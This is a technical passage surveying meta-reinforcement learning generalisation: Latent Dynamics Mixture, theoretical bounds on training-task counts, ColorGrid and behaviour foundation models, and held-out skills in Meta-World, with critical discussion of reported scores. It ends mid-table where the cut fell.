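Latent Dynamics Mixture (LDM) adds invented tasks to meta-training. It combines an RL²-style policy with a separate encoder and decoder like VariBAD's.

1. Fourteen copies of the agent, called normal workers, each play a training task. The encoder turns each worker's experience into a vector mᵢ.
2. LDM draws random weights αᵢ that add up to 1 and keeps them fixed for the whole trial. It computes a mixed vector m̂ = α₁m₁ + … + α₁₄m₁₄.
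3. Two further copies, the mixture workers, move around a real training environment. The decoder replaces the real reward with the one it predicts from m̂ and the agent's new cell.
4. The shared policy learns from both kinds of worker. The encoder and decoder learn only from real tasks.

For example, mixing a task that rewards moving east with one that rewards moving north can produce a task that rewards moving north-east. The agent practises inferring such a task and acting on what it inferred.

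The decoder can easily spoil this procedure. Test cells never give a reward during training, so the decoder learns to predict zero reward there whatever m contains, which is the same narrow prior the agent learned. Lee and Chung therefore applied dropout, which randomly blanks out parts of an input during training, to the decoder's information about the cell. At a rate of 70%, the decoder had to rely more on m and began to predict high rewards for some test cells. At 90%, the decoder became hard to train and the agent's performance fell.

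With these settings, LDM reached 19 of the 27 test goals on average. If those goals were at typical distances and the agent went straight to them in the last episode, its average return would be about 16 out of a possible 24.5. In Lee and Chung's example trial, the agent searched the training cells first, then the test cells, and from the second episode went straight to the goal. A Bayesian learner with a small ε would behave similarly. Going straight to the goal in the second episode is good evidence of task inference, because the agent had never received a real reward for staying on that cell.

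The figure of 19 may make performance look slightly better than it is, because Lee and Chung compared dropout rates on the test goals and mention no separate validation goals.

### Where the mixtures have to land

LDM needs no data from the test tasks, but it assumes that mixtures of training tasks resemble them, or at least lead the agent to explore in the right places. The main gridworld suits mixing very well because its test goals lie between two groups of training goals.

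A setting β controls how far the mixtures can go beyond the training tasks. The weights are

αᵢ = βwᵢ − (β − 1)/n,

where n is the number of normal workers and the wᵢ are random non-negative numbers that add up to 1. With β = 1, every weight lies between 0 and 1, so m̂ is an average of the training vectors. With a larger β, some weights can be negative, and m̂ can fall outside the range of those vectors. Lee and Chung tested this by moving the outer training goals inwards, so that some test goals lay beyond them. Raising β improved returns on the goals outside and reduced them on the goals in between. The experimenter therefore has to guess which kind of test task to expect.

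Lee and Chung also tested three locomotion problems in a physics simulator, with a four-legged "ant" and a two-legged "half-cheetah". All three use parametric variation, with gaps left in the training range.

| Problem | Training tasks | Tasks used for the test score |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, direction | 0°, 90°, 180°, 270° | 45°, 135°, 225°, 315° |
| Ant, distance to goal | 0 to 1 and 2.5 to 3, any direction | 1.75, in four directions |
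| Half-cheetah, target speed | 0 to 0.5 and 3 to 3.5 | 0.75, 1.25, 1.75, 2.25, 2.75 |

LDM had higher test returns than every other method trained on the same tasks, including RL², VariBAD and several gradient-based agents. The VariBAD oracle, which trained on the whole range, had the highest returns on all three problems. For the ant's goals, Lee and Chung set β to 2, because averaging 14 goals spread around a circle mostly produces goals near the centre.

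Lee and Chung argue that the test speeds are new tasks, even though a cheetah passes through them while accelerating to 3, because it never learned to hold those speeds or to recognise the rewards associated with them. That seems right, but the locomotion problems require less exploration than the gridworld. The reward at every step gives information about the target, so the agent does not need to search for it. The locomotion results mainly show that LDM's policy can act on an unfamiliar estimate of the task.

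*Task-Aware Virtual Training* (2025) provides a later, outside check. Its method, TAVT, also trains on imaginary tasks, but it arranges the task vectors so that the distance between them reflects how much the tasks' rewards and dynamics differ. It also trains a second network to tell invented data from real data, and uses that network to make the invented data more realistic. The paper includes tests of a robot arm that has to reach a point or push an object to it. The training goals came from either the outer or the inner part of the space, and the test goals from the other part. The table gives average success rates.

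| Skill and test goals | RL² | VariBAD | LDM | TAVT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach, inner goals | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Reach, outer goals | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Push, inner goals | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| Push, outer goals | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.92 |

LDM and VariBAD have almost the same average score over the four tests, 0.79 and 0.78. The comparison used default settings for the older methods, so tuning might have helped LDM. Even so, LDM's clear advantage over VariBAD on the grid did not carry over to the robot arm. LDM also failed on two problems in which the body mass of a simulated robot changed between tasks. Its decoder predicts only rewards, so it can't generate tasks with new dynamics.

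### How many training tasks are enough

However long the agent practised on the same 18 cells, it would not have learned about the other 27. The main theoretical results concern an easier case, in which training and test tasks come independently from the same distribution. They address how many training tasks an agent needs to come close to Bayes-optimal behaviour on new ones.

Tamar, Soudry and Zisselman (2021), in *Regularization Guarantees Generalization in Bayesian Reinforcement Learning through Algorithmic Stability*, measure the shortfall as *regret*, which is how much worse an agent is expected to perform over a trial of T steps than the Bayes-optimal agent. They first bound the regret of an agent that behaves optimally on its N training tasks, using a simple argument that counts all possible policies, but the N required grows exponentially with T.

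They then prove that some problems are this hard. In their example, each task is a secret binary code of T digits. The environment reveals the digits one at a time, with occasional errors, and the agent must finish with an action that depends on the code. If all codes are equally likely, 2ᵀ random training tasks still leave about 37% of the codes unseen, and the agent can't work out the right action for those from the codes it has seen. Several episodes per trial would help a great deal, because the agent could try an action in the first episode, see the result and choose correctly afterwards.

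Tamar and colleagues obtain better bounds by adding a penalty on the policy. One of these bounds requires that no two tasks produce completely different histories under the same policy. They point out that no guarantee is possible if a test task leads to states that were impossible in training. The gridworld breaks the condition on histories, since a reward of 1 on a given cell can occur in only one task. Another bound, for a finite set of tasks, avoids both this condition and the exponential dependence on T, but it weakens as the rarest task becomes less likely.

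*Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks* (Rimon, Tamar and Adler, 2022) instead describes each task by d numbers, such as the coordinates of a goal, and estimates the distribution of tasks by placing a small bell curve over each training task. The agent then uses the Bayes-optimal policy for the estimated distribution. Replacing the true distribution f with the estimate f̂ changes any policy's expected cost by at most C × T × ‖f − f̂‖₁, where C is the largest cost of a single step, T is the number of steps, and ‖f − f̂‖₁ is the total difference between the two distributions. The regret is at most twice this amount, because the error can affect the expected costs of both the chosen policy and the ideal one.

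With n training tasks, the final bound holds with probability at least 1 − 1/n:

regret ≤ 2 × C × T × V × C_d × (log n / n)^(α/(2α + d)).

V is the volume of the space of possible tasks, and C_d is a constant that depends on d and on the shape of the distribution. The bound assumes that

- the training tasks are independent draws from the distribution that also supplies the test tasks;
- the space of tasks is bounded, and so is the density of tasks within it;
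- the density changes smoothly, to a degree set by α, which is at most 1;
- the width of the bell curves is optimal, and the agent can find the exact Bayes-optimal policy for the estimate.

The bound is now linear in T, but the number of training tasks needed to halve it grows exponentially with d. With α = 1 and the logarithm ignored, halving the bound takes 8 times as many training tasks when d = 1, 16 times as many when d = 2, and 4,096 times as many when d = 10. The choice of task description therefore matters, because it determines d. A full table of transition and reward probabilities for a 7×7 grid with five actions and two reward values has 12,495 entries, but two coordinates are enough to specify the goal. Rimon and colleagues prove a second bound for tasks that lie close to a low-dimensional subspace, and its exponent depends on the dimension of that subspace.

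Rimon and colleagues also tested the idea on a hidden goal somewhere along a half-circle. They trained VariBAD on a fixed set of tasks, with or without extra "dream" tasks drawn from the bell curves, and tested it on 50 other goals. The dream tasks gave a modest improvement with 20 and 30 training tasks. With 10, both versions failed, and with 40, plain VariBAD was already close to optimal. Mixing task vectors, as LDM does, did not work as well. Rimon and colleagues suggest this may be because mixtures of points on the arc would fall inside the half-circle, where there are no goals.

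The bound is much too loose to predict these numbers. When the goal's angle ranges from 0 to π, as in the paper's example, the constants keep the bound above the worst possible regret until there are more than 100 million training tasks. The bound is useful because it shows what the difficulty depends on.

Later theory has extended these results in two directions. *MAMBA* (2024) considers tasks that consist of K independent parts, such as a row of rooms with a hidden goal in each. If the learner estimates the distribution of each part separately, the exponent depends only on the dimension D of a single part:

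regret ≤ K × O((log N / N)^(α/(2α + D))).

For four rooms with one unknown number each and α = 1, the exponent is 1/3 instead of 1/6. Existing agents don't automatically benefit from this structure. On 1,000 held-out tasks, VariBAD's return fell from 158.7 with three rooms to 0.9 with five. *MAMBA* introduces an agent that predicts one step ahead instead of the whole trial, and its return fell only from 156.2 to 113.1.

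The other direction allows the test distribution to differ from the training distribution. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* bounds the generalisation gap by a sum of three terms. One measures how much the learned starting point depends on the particular training tasks, and it shrinks as their number grows. Another measures how much each adapted policy retains about its own task, and it remains even with infinitely many training tasks. The third is

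√(2 × KL(P ‖ Q)) / (1 − γ),

where P and Q are the training and test distributions and γ is the discount factor. More training tasks do not reduce this term either. In Lee and Chung's gridworld it is infinite, because the training goals never occur in the test, so the bound guarantees nothing there. LDM's 19 goals out of 27 depend on an assumption about how the tasks are arranged, which this bound does not include.

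The same paper also analyses training on a broad set of tasks and testing on a small part of it. In this case, the bound can get worse as the training set grows, unless the number of tasks related to the test grows too. Having many training tasks may therefore not be enough, even for generated sets such as XLand's, which contain millions.

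## ColorGrid: holding out environments and rewards separately

In Lee and Chung's gridworld, tasks differ only in where the reward is. When tasks also differ in their dynamics, an agent could score low on held-out tasks because it misjudged the environment, the reward or both. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Jake Grigsby and colleagues built a benchmark, ColorGrid, to separate these possibilities.

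The agent moves around an n×n grid, by at most one cell in each direction per step. Every cell has its own random reward, so the best plan is to find the cell with the highest reward and stay there. A hidden permutation relabels the cells, so the agent sees only a scrambled version of its position. Moving right from the cell labelled 7 might lead to the cell labelled 52 in one layout and the cell labelled 13 in another. To return to a good cell, the agent has to work out which cells are neighbours.

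There are (n²)! ways to permute the cells, or about 6 × 10¹²⁰ layouts for n = 9. Grigsby and colleagues drew 10,000 layouts and 10,000 reward grids for training, and another 10,000 of each for testing. Because the layouts and reward grids are listed separately, an experimenter can combine familiar layouts with new rewards, or new layouts with familiar rewards.

In training, each layout is paired by default with one reward grid, so an agent that had memorised the pairs could recognise the layout and recall the best cell without searching for it. Three moves are usually enough to recognise a training layout, because entering a new cell gives about 6 bits of information about the layout and identifying one of 10,000 layouts takes about 13 bits. The main comparison removes this shortcut by combining every layout with every reward grid.

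### Six episodes on an 81-cell grid

For the main comparison, Grigsby and colleagues set n to 9 and varied the number of training layouts and the number of training reward grids. The agents learned from recordings of random movement and then had six episodes of 80 steps to adapt to each test task. Each agent's score is its return divided by the return of an oracle that teleports to the best cell and stays there. Most of the results appear only as curves, which show the agents' ranking more clearly than the exact differences between them.

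The meta-RL agent was a version of RL² adapted to recorded data. Its held-out scores improved with more layouts and with more reward grids, but the generalisation gap closed only with many of both.

A likely reason is that a short list of layouts or reward grids is easy to memorise. Cell rewards are random decimals, so the agent can identify which of ten training grids it is in from a single reward, then go to that grid's best cell from memory. This fails on a new reward grid, however many layouts the agent has practised on. The same narrow prior made agents overlook the hidden goals in Lee and Chung's test.

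The random recordings put the meta-RL agent at a disadvantage. On a 5×5 grid, it did substantially better when it collected its own training data.

The other agent, a *behaviour foundation model* (BFM), showed the opposite pattern. It adapted to any reward grid when trained on one layout, but when it was trained on several, its performance collapsed even on those layouts.

### How a behaviour foundation model infers a reward

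A BFM trains in an environment without rewards and learns policies for a wide range of rewards it might later receive. This is called *zero-shot reinforcement learning*, which *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) defines as solving any task in an environment without further training or planning. Despite the name, the agent usually receives many examples of the new reward.

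The method describes each state s by a list of numbers φ(s), called features, and assumes that every reward is a weighted sum of them:

r(s) ≈ φ(s) · z.

The vector z holds the weights and so represents the reward function. Suppose a grid has one feature per cell, equal to 1 when the agent is in that cell and 0 otherwise. Then z is the list of cell rewards.

For each z, the BFM learns a policy π_z and its *successor features* ψ, the discounted sum of the features that the agent can expect to meet if it follows that policy. In the grid example, ψ measures how much time the agent will spend in each cell. The expected return is

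Q(s, a, z) = ψ(s, a, z) · z.

Learning ψ requires no rewards because ψ depends only on how the agent moves. Training draws many vectors z and improves the policy for each. When given a real reward, the agent only has to find the matching z, which it can do by linear regression on states labelled with their rewards.

The standard version assumes that the agent knows the whole reward function at test time. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) points out that the agent then has no uncertainty about the reward, and so no reason to explore. *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues, 2025) removed the assumption. Its agent updates the regression after every step, keeps a region of vectors that fit the rewards so far, and acts on the most promising one. The method was tested on three simulated robots with four rewards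 each. Within five episodes, or 5,000 steps, it matched a version that had received 50,000 labelled states in advance.

This allowed a direct comparison with meta-RL, for which Grigsby and colleagues used a variant that draws a new z at random from the agent's current belief at every step. The belief starts as a bell curve over all vectors z, so it doesn't rule out any reward that the features can express. Training an RL² agent on ten reward grids doesn't guarantee this. But the broad prior slows learning, and on the 9×9 grid the BFM's scores had barely levelled off after six episodes.

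### Why several environments break the model

Successor features describe where a policy leads, which depends on the environment. Suppose the nearest door is on the left in one building and on the right in another. A BFM that cannot tell the buildings apart learns an average of the two futures, and the resulting policy may lead into the wall between the doors. Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, call this interference. It differs from memorisation because it affects training environments as well as new ones.

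They compared several remedies in randomly generated mazes (30 for training, 20 held out) and on a simulated ant in a hidden wind (16 wind directions for training, 4 held out). One agent received a one-hot identifier of the environment. Two others received an estimate of the environment that a transformer computed from one run of random exploration. Higher scores are better.

| Agent | Mazes, training | Mazes, held out | Ant, training | Ant, held out |
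|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BFM | 0.20 | 0.10 | 390 | 250 |
| With one-hot identifier | 0.92 | 0.08 | 780 | 50 |
| With estimate | 0.76 | 0.45 | 680 | 550 |
| With estimate and separate policy regions | 0.88 | 0.55 | 740 | 640 |

The identifier removed the interference in training but was useless in new environments because it was one-hot. The estimate transferred much better because it came from evidence that is also available in new environments. The last agent did better still by reserving a separate region of vectors z for each kind of environment. Jeen, Bewley and Cullen (2025), in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability*, likewise found that memory helps BFMs when a change in the dynamics is partly hidden.

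Grigsby and colleagues needed an estimate that the agent could update at every step. Their transformer reads the trial so far and outputs a context vector, which the BFM treats as part of the current state. The transformer learns through two kinds of prediction:

- which action took the agent from one state to the next;
- what the next state will be, in the network's own encoded form.

Both are easier if the context vector identifies the environment, and neither requires a reward or an environment label. The transformer also needs past actions as input, and Grigsby and colleagues delayed these by two steps so that it couldn't copy the action it was supposed to predict.

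They combined this with *TD-JEPA* (2025), a BFM algorithm that learns features by predicting encoded future states. TD-JEPA collapsed across ColorGrid layouts without the context vector. Adding the vector let the agent adapt again, and its held-out scores then rose with the number of training tasks.

They also tried the idea on a simulated humanoid robot that had to copy recorded human movements under varying wind and gravity. The table shows the average error in joint position, where lower is better.

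| Training | Familiar conditions | Out-of-distribution conditions |
|---|---|---|
| No variation in wind or gravity | 117.2 | 194.7 |
| Varied, without context | 132.7 | 151.6 |
| Varied, with context | 121.5 | 145.9 |

In familiar conditions, the context vector recovered 72% of the accuracy the robot had lost by training on varied conditions. It helped less in the out-of-distribution conditions, where most of the improvement came from the varied training.

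### One policy with adjustable aims

A BFM with a context vector can adapt to new layouts and new rewards, but it makes no use of any rewards available during training. MetaBFM, the main method in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, adds ordinary meta-RL to it. The policy is trained to maximise

(1 − α) × Q_SF + α × Q_R,

where Q_SF is the return predicted from successor features. Q_R is a second prediction, learned from a mixture of rewards: (1 − β) × curiosity reward + β × task reward. The curiosity reward pays for reaching states that are new within the trial and for encountering transitions that the context network predicted badly. Training varies α and β at random and gives both to the policy as inputs, so an experimenter can set them at test time.

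With α = β = 0, MetaBFM is in *zero-shot mode*, where it infers z by regression and follows the matching policy. With α = β = 1, it is in *reward-following mode* and acts as an ordinary meta-RL agent. With α = 1 and β = 0, it explores. On a 5×5 ColorGrid with sparse rewards, exploring first and then switching to zero-shot mode worked better than using zero-shot mode throughout.

When MetaBFM trained on few ColorGrid rewards, its zero-shot mode did not overfit as the meta-RL agent did. With more rewards, its reward-following mode matched that agent. The experimenter still has to choose the mode, which Grigsby and colleagues acknowledge may require validation tasks.

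### Wind with one quadrant missing

In the Wind test, a point starts at the centre of a circle and must reach a hidden goal on the edge while a hidden wind pushes it off course. Grigsby and colleagues sampled 80 winds and 80 goals, but kept goals in the upper-left quadrant out of training. Training trials lasted three episodes of up to 75 steps.

MetaBFM almost matched the meta-RL agent on new goals in the three training quadrants. On goals in the missing quadrant, its zero-shot mode did significantly better than the meta-RL agent and kept improving for more than 20 episodes. Meta-RL agents rarely keep improving for so much longer than their training trials. Grigsby and colleagues suggest that MetaBFM can do this because the regression estimates the reward outside the policy network.

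The missing quadrant is a demanding test. *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports larger gaps on tasks outside the training range than within it. Here, as on Rimon and colleagues' half-circle, averaging training goals gives points inside the arc and never the missing goals.

Even so, 20 episodes is slow. Outside the goal area, the reward is e^(−d), where d is the distance to the goal, so each reward determines the distance exactly. An agent that knew this formula could locate the goal in its first episode from the rewards at three points that are not in a line. The regression has to approximate the formula with learned features, which may explain why it takes so long.

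Success against the wind is weaker evidence of inference. The wind is the same at every step, so an agent can work it out after one step by subtracting its intended movement from its actual movement. The agent's position may also reveal the wind. *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?* (Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues, 2026) studied a different grid with a hidden wind and measured how much knowing the wind improves a prediction of the next state. The improvement was 0.871 with all positions and winds weighted equally, but only 0.077 in the states that a randomly moving agent visited. An agent that has drifted to the right-hand wall, for example, can guess the wind's direction without any memory. Moving the agent to a random position every ten steps raised the improvement to 0.411.

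ColorGrid avoids this problem because the agent's position gives almost no information about which cells are neighbours. A good score on new layouts is therefore better evidence that the agent inferred the dynamics.

### Ten thousand bodies and one reward

The walker test is an extreme case of separating dynamics from rewards, because all training tasks had the same reward, for walking forwards. The agent controls a simulated two-legged robot. The robot's body shape, joint ranges and motor damping vary between tasks, as does the ground friction. Grigsby and colleagues trained the agent on 10,000 variations and held out another 1,000. Training trials lasted two episodes of 250 steps each.

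On the held-out bodies, MetaBFM in reward-following mode did about as well as the meta-RL agent at walking and at the closely related tasks of standing and running. Zero-shot mode was noticeably weaker at walking, but it did better than the meta-RL agent at walking backwards, crouching and walking in a crouch. The meta-RL agent did not follow these new rewards, whereas zero-shot mode kept improving well beyond two episodes in tests that ran for 30.

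Training did not require the meta-RL agent to learn to use the reward. There was only one reward function, so the agent could score perfectly by walking forwards whatever rewards it received. In the terms of the pose experiments, the tasks were not mutually exclusive with respect to reward. An agent can therefore infer its body from evidence in the trial but memorise its objective, and a test that varied only the bodies would not detect the memorisation.

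In the backward-walking task, a robot that stands upright without moving earns half of the maximum reward, so only a score clearly above half shows that it has learned to walk backwards.

### New skills and new objectives in Meta-World

The results were less favourable on Meta-World, a set of 50 robot-arm skills such as opening doors and pressing buttons. Grigsby and colleagues trained on 45 skills with 100 goal positions each and held out the other five. They hid the goal coordinates, so the agent had to infer both the skill and the goal. To save computation, they started MetaBFM with recordings of an earlier meta-RL agent, and it then collected more data itself. The results come from a single training run.

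In reward-following mode, MetaBFM matched the meta-RL agent on the 45 training skills, but both modes failed on the five held-out skills. Grigsby and colleagues also varied how widely the agent samples z around its current estimate. On the training skills, wider sampling hurt performance in the second episode but led to steady improvement over 25 episodes. Success on the held-out skills stayed near zero at every setting. *METTA* reports success rates above 50% on held-out Meta-World skills, but its agent can see the goal coordinates, which makes the problem easier.

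Failure on a new skill could mean that the agent did not recognise the objective or that it had never learned the movements needed. To test recognition alone, Grigsby and colleagues gave all 50 environments a new reward for moving the gripper to a hidden point. They chose only points near places that MetaBFM had visited in its exploration mode, so the required movements were familiar. In zero-shot mode, MetaBFM kept improving well past the two episodes of a training trial, while in reward-following mode it stayed near chance.

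In the reward-following mode, the agent had not learned to respond to the new reward with the necessary movements. The movements themselves can't have been missing, because both modes use the same network. Training on more varied rewards should help with this kind of failure, as it did in ColorGrid.

Zero-shot mode is more likely to have failed on the five held-out skills because the BFM lacked the necessary behaviour. The regression can identify a new objective, but it can only select among policies the BFM has learned, and there may be none that include the movements an unfamiliar object requires. Adding reward functions would not be enough if the agent's experience still lacked those movements.

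This explanation is uncertain because the new reward depends only on the gripper's position, which the agent observes directly. Rewards for manipulating an unfamiliar object may be harder to express with the learned features, and the agent would then also fail to recognise the objective. Checking how accurately the features predict the held-out rewards would help test the explanation but might not settle it. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) shows that the quality of an inferred z also depends on the behaviour it produces, so a z that predicts the rewards well can still select a poor policy.

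## Meta-World: holding out whole manipulation skills

Meta-World, the robot-arm benchmark on which MetaBFM failed, holds out whole skills because earlier tests of meta-RL were narrow. A typical one changed only the direction or speed at which a simulated robot had to run. Yu, Quillen and colleagues (2019) argued in *Meta-World* that training on such parametric variation gives an agent little chance of learning an entirely new skill quickly.

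### Fifty skills and three splits

In all 50 skills, the agent controls the same simulated arm at the same table. The skills include opening a door, closing a drawer, pressing a button and pushing a puck. At each step, the agent moves the gripper a short distance and sets how hard its fingers squeeze. It observes 39 numbers, which give the gripper's position, how far it is open, the positions and orientations of up to two objects, the same measurements from the previous step, and the goal's position. Experimenters can hide the goal by setting its three coordinates to zero.

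At each step, the agent receives a reward from 0 to 10, which includes credit for partial progress such as reaching for an object or grasping it. An agent can therefore get a high return without completing the task, so Yu and colleagues score agents by success rate. For most skills, an episode succeeds if the object ends up within a small distance of its goal, such as 5 centimetres.

A task in Meta-World consists of a reward function, a starting position for the object and a goal position, so each skill is a family of infinitely many tasks. Moving the puck's goal position is parametric variation because a few coordinates describe the change, but changing coordinates cannot turn pushing a puck into opening a window. The benchmark has three splits for meta-RL.

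| Split | Meta-training | Held out | New at meta-testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML1 | 50 object and goal positions for one skill | 50 other positions for the same skill | Positions |
| ML10 | 10 skills with varying positions | 5 skills | Skills |
| ML45 | 45 skills with varying positions | 5 skills | Skills |

ML10 holds out closing a door, opening a drawer, pulling a lever, placing an object on a shelf and sweeping an object into a hole. ML45 holds out locking a door, unlocking a door, closing a box, moving an object between bins and inserting the gripper into a hole. Meta-World has 50 skills in total, and ML45 trains on the other 45, including all five that ML10 holds out.

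Yu and colleagues chose training skills that resemble the test skills. ML10, for example, trains on opening a door and closing a drawer, and tests on closing a door and opening a drawer. The held-out skills are therefore not random draws from the same distribution as the training skills, so they do not meet the sampling requirement of Rimon and colleagues' bounds. A score on ML10 or ML45 measures performance on new skills that mostly have close relatives in training, and it may be a poor guide to performance on skills that have none.

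### Why the objects move

Yu and colleagues randomised the positions of objects and goals within each skill. If the door always stood in one place and the drawer in another, an agent could recognise the skill from the object's location and recall the right movements. Randomisation also makes the skills overlap. From some starting positions, closing a drawer and pushing a block look almost the same and need similar movements. This overlap should help an agent transfer what it has learned.

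The list of numbers the agent observes also contains other cues to the task. When a skill involves only one object, the places reserved for a second are filled with zeros, so the agent can tell how many objects there are. Yu and colleagues warn that camera images could reveal the task and encourage memorisation. The list of numbers poses the same risk to a lesser degree.

An agent has to recognise the skill somehow, and this is a problem only if training does not also force it to use evidence from the trial. If the agent can identify each training skill from the objects and can also see the goal, the current observation contains all it needs. It can then perform perfectly in training while ignoring its history, which is complete memorisation as Yin and colleagues define it. If the goal is hidden, the same observation requires different movements in different tasks, and the agent has to find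 the goal from its rewards. Two papers can therefore use the same split but test very different abilities, depending on whether the agent can see the goal.

### The original scores

Yu and colleagues tested RL², MAML and PEARL with ten training runs each. The table gives success rates in per cent from a later revision of their paper, with the generalisation gap added. These scores are now mainly of historical interest.

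| Agent | ML10 training | ML10 held out | ML10 gap | ML45 training | ML45 held out | ML45 gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL² | 86.9 | 35.8 | 51.1 | 70 | 33.3 | 36.7 |
| MAML | 44.4 | 31.6 | 12.8 | 40.7 | 39.9 | 0.8 |
| PEARL | 23.2 | 13 | 10.2 | 14.5 | 22 | −7.5 |

The paper reports inconsistent ML10 results for the held-out skills. The text gives 35% for MAML and 31% for RL², but the table has these numbers reversed. A figure caption repeats the table's numbers, so the mistake is probably in the text.

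The gap between training and test success is a poor measure of memorisation here. MAML's gap on ML45 is close to zero because it learned fewer than half of its training skills. PEARL did better on the held-out skills than in training, which memorisation can't explain. The five test skills may be easier than the average training skill.

Each of these figures is the maximum success rate an agent reached at any point in training. Taking the maximum on the test skills amounts to using them to decide when to stop training, and it inflates scores that peaked by chance. *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* (You and Kurniawati, 2025) cites the same paper for a PEARL success rate below 3% on ML10, compared with 13% in the table. The lower figure presumably describes PEARL's performance away from its peak.

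There are also very few test skills. An agent that goes from never succeeding at one of them to always succeeding gains 20 points, so the 4.2 points between RL² and MAML on ML10 amount to about a fifth of one skill. Suppose that an agent can fully solve half of all possible skills and none of the others. Its average over five randomly chosen skills would have a standard deviation of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 5) ≈ 0.22,

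or 22 points. Repeating the training ten times evens out luck in training, but every run faces the same five skills. The scores can rank agents on those five much more reliably than they can predict success on a sixth.

### Changed rewards and more training skills

Published Meta-World results are not all comparable. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-World+*, found that the benchmark's reward functions had changed without documentation. In the first version, V1, the reward for picking up and placing an object ranges from slightly below zero to about 1,200, while in V2 the rewards for every skill range from 0 to 10. Researchers compared their own results under one version with results copied from papers that used the other.

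The version matters a great deal for multi-task agents, which receive the skill's label. One such method, PaCo, scored 26.2% with V1 and 73.6% with V2 on the same ten skills. McLean and colleagues tested two meta-RL methods, MAML and RL², with both versions on ML10 and ML45. MAML did equally well with either version, while RL² matched MAML with V2 but did much worse with V1.

McLean and colleagues attribute the drop to the way RL² uses rewards. The agent receives the last reward as an input, and V1 rewards were large and unscaled. MAML uses rewards only to calculate its updates, and a correction in that calculation keeps the numbers small. Because rewards are part of RL²'s evidence about the task, changing their scale can make that evidence harder to use even if the best behaviour stays the same.

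With V2 rewards, McLean and colleagues found no statistically detectable difference between MAML and RL² on either split. In the original table, which also used rewards from 0 to 10, RL² scored higher on ML10 and MAML scored higher on ML45. McLean and colleagues let each agent adapt for ten episodes before scoring it, and they averaged the middle half of the scores instead of taking maxima. Their comparison is therefore better, and it suggests that the original rankings were mostly noise.

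They also added a split with 25 training skills and found that MAML scored about the same with 10, 25 or 45, which is surprising because a wider range of training tasks should help an agent to generalise. ML10 and ML45 test different skills, so harder test skills in ML45 could cancel out a benefit from more training skills. MAML also failed on most of its training skills in the original ML45 results, and an agent can't gain much from extra skills it hasn't learned. An experiment that raised the number of training skills from 10 to 45 while keeping the same five test skills would give a clearer answer.

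### Which skills transfer

Atamuradov (2025), in *Evaluating Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning on MetaWorld ML10 Benchmark*, trained MAML on eight skills instead of the usual ten. The overall success rate on the five held-out skills was 13.2%. The paper also reports a result for each skill, which can show patterns that the average hides.

| Held-out skill | Success | Closest training skill | Success |
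|---|---|---|---|
| Close a door | 42% | Open a door | 80% |
| Sweep into a hole | 20% | Sweep | 25% |
| Open a drawer | 4% | Close a drawer | 55% |
| Place on a shelf | 0% | None obvious | – |
| Pull a lever | 0% | None obvious | – |

Two skills account for almost the whole average, and both are similar to skills in the training set. Training on a similar skill was not enough for opening a drawer, though. An agent can close a drawer by pushing it, but to open one it has to get hold of the handle and pull. Going from opening a door to closing it is probably easier, since closing needs only a push.

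On the drawer and shelf skills, one gradient step raised the return considerably, but the success rate stayed at or near zero. The agent was probably collecting rewards for partial progress, such as moving towards the object. MAML had therefore adapted to the new task in some sense without learning the skill. Early in training, the agent did better on the test skills than on the training skills. Its test score then levelled off and fell slightly while its training score kept rising, so a table of maximum scores would have shown the earlier peak.

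*Efficient Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (Shala, Biedenkapp and colleagues, 2025) introduced ECET, a more capable agent that showed some of the same pattern. One transformer summarises a sequence of steps from each episode, and another combines the summaries into a description of the task. ECET succeeded on more than 80% of attempts at new positions in ML1 pushing. On held-out skills it reached about 35% in ML10 and 40% in ML45, compared with training scores above 80% and 60%. Shala and colleagues give closing the door and sweeping into the hole as examples of its success on ML10, the same two skills that MAML had partly managed. They acknowledge that ECET relies on similarities between tasks and has limited success on completely different ones.

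ECET beat the older agents in Shala and colleagues' own runs, but its 35% on ML10 is no higher than the 35.8% that Yu and colleagues reported for RL². The two papers used different training budgets and scoring methods, so we can learn little from comparing their scores, and the similar results don't show that progress had stopped.

### Inferring a new skill within one episode

You and Kurniawati's agent, GLiBRL, gives the task-inference step an exact formula. Like a behaviour foundation model, it treats rewards as a weighted sum of learned features φ, here with added noise:

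r ≈ φ(s, a, s′) · w.

Only the weights w differ between tasks. The agent starts with a bell-shaped belief about w and updates it by Bayes' rule after every step. Let Φ be the matrix of features seen so far, **r** the list of rewards, w₀ the initial guess and Λ the confidence in that guess. The updated estimate is

w̄ = (ΦᵀΦ + Λ)⁻¹ (Φᵀ**r** + Λw₀).

Suppose there is one feature, always equal to 1, and every reward is 2. With w₀ = 0 and Λ = 1, the estimate after n steps is 2n/(n + 1). It starts at 0 and reaches 1 after one step, 1.5 after three and 1.8 after nine. A second model of the same kind predicts the next state.

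Unlike a behaviour foundation model, GLiBRL learns its policy from the training rewards. The policy receives the estimates without a measure of their uncertainty, because adding one made training unstable. GLiBRL also rescales the estimates to nearly constant length. The policy therefore has little information about how reliable an estimate is, and a Bayes-optimal agent needs that information to decide whether to keep exploring.

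You and Kurniawati report *zero-shot* performance, by which they mean that the agent has no experience of the test task before scoring starts but updates its estimate during the scored episode. This is stricter than the ten practice episodes that McLean and colleagues allow. On both ML10 and ML45, GLiBRL had a higher overall success rate than the seven other agents it was compared with.

The results for individual skills are more mixed. You and Kurniawati ranked seven of the agents on each ML10 test skill and averaged the ranks over training. Four of those agents appear below, and lower average ranks are better.

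| Held-out skill | GLiBRL | MAML | ECET | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a door | 1.48 | 2.19 | 4.38 | 3.62 |
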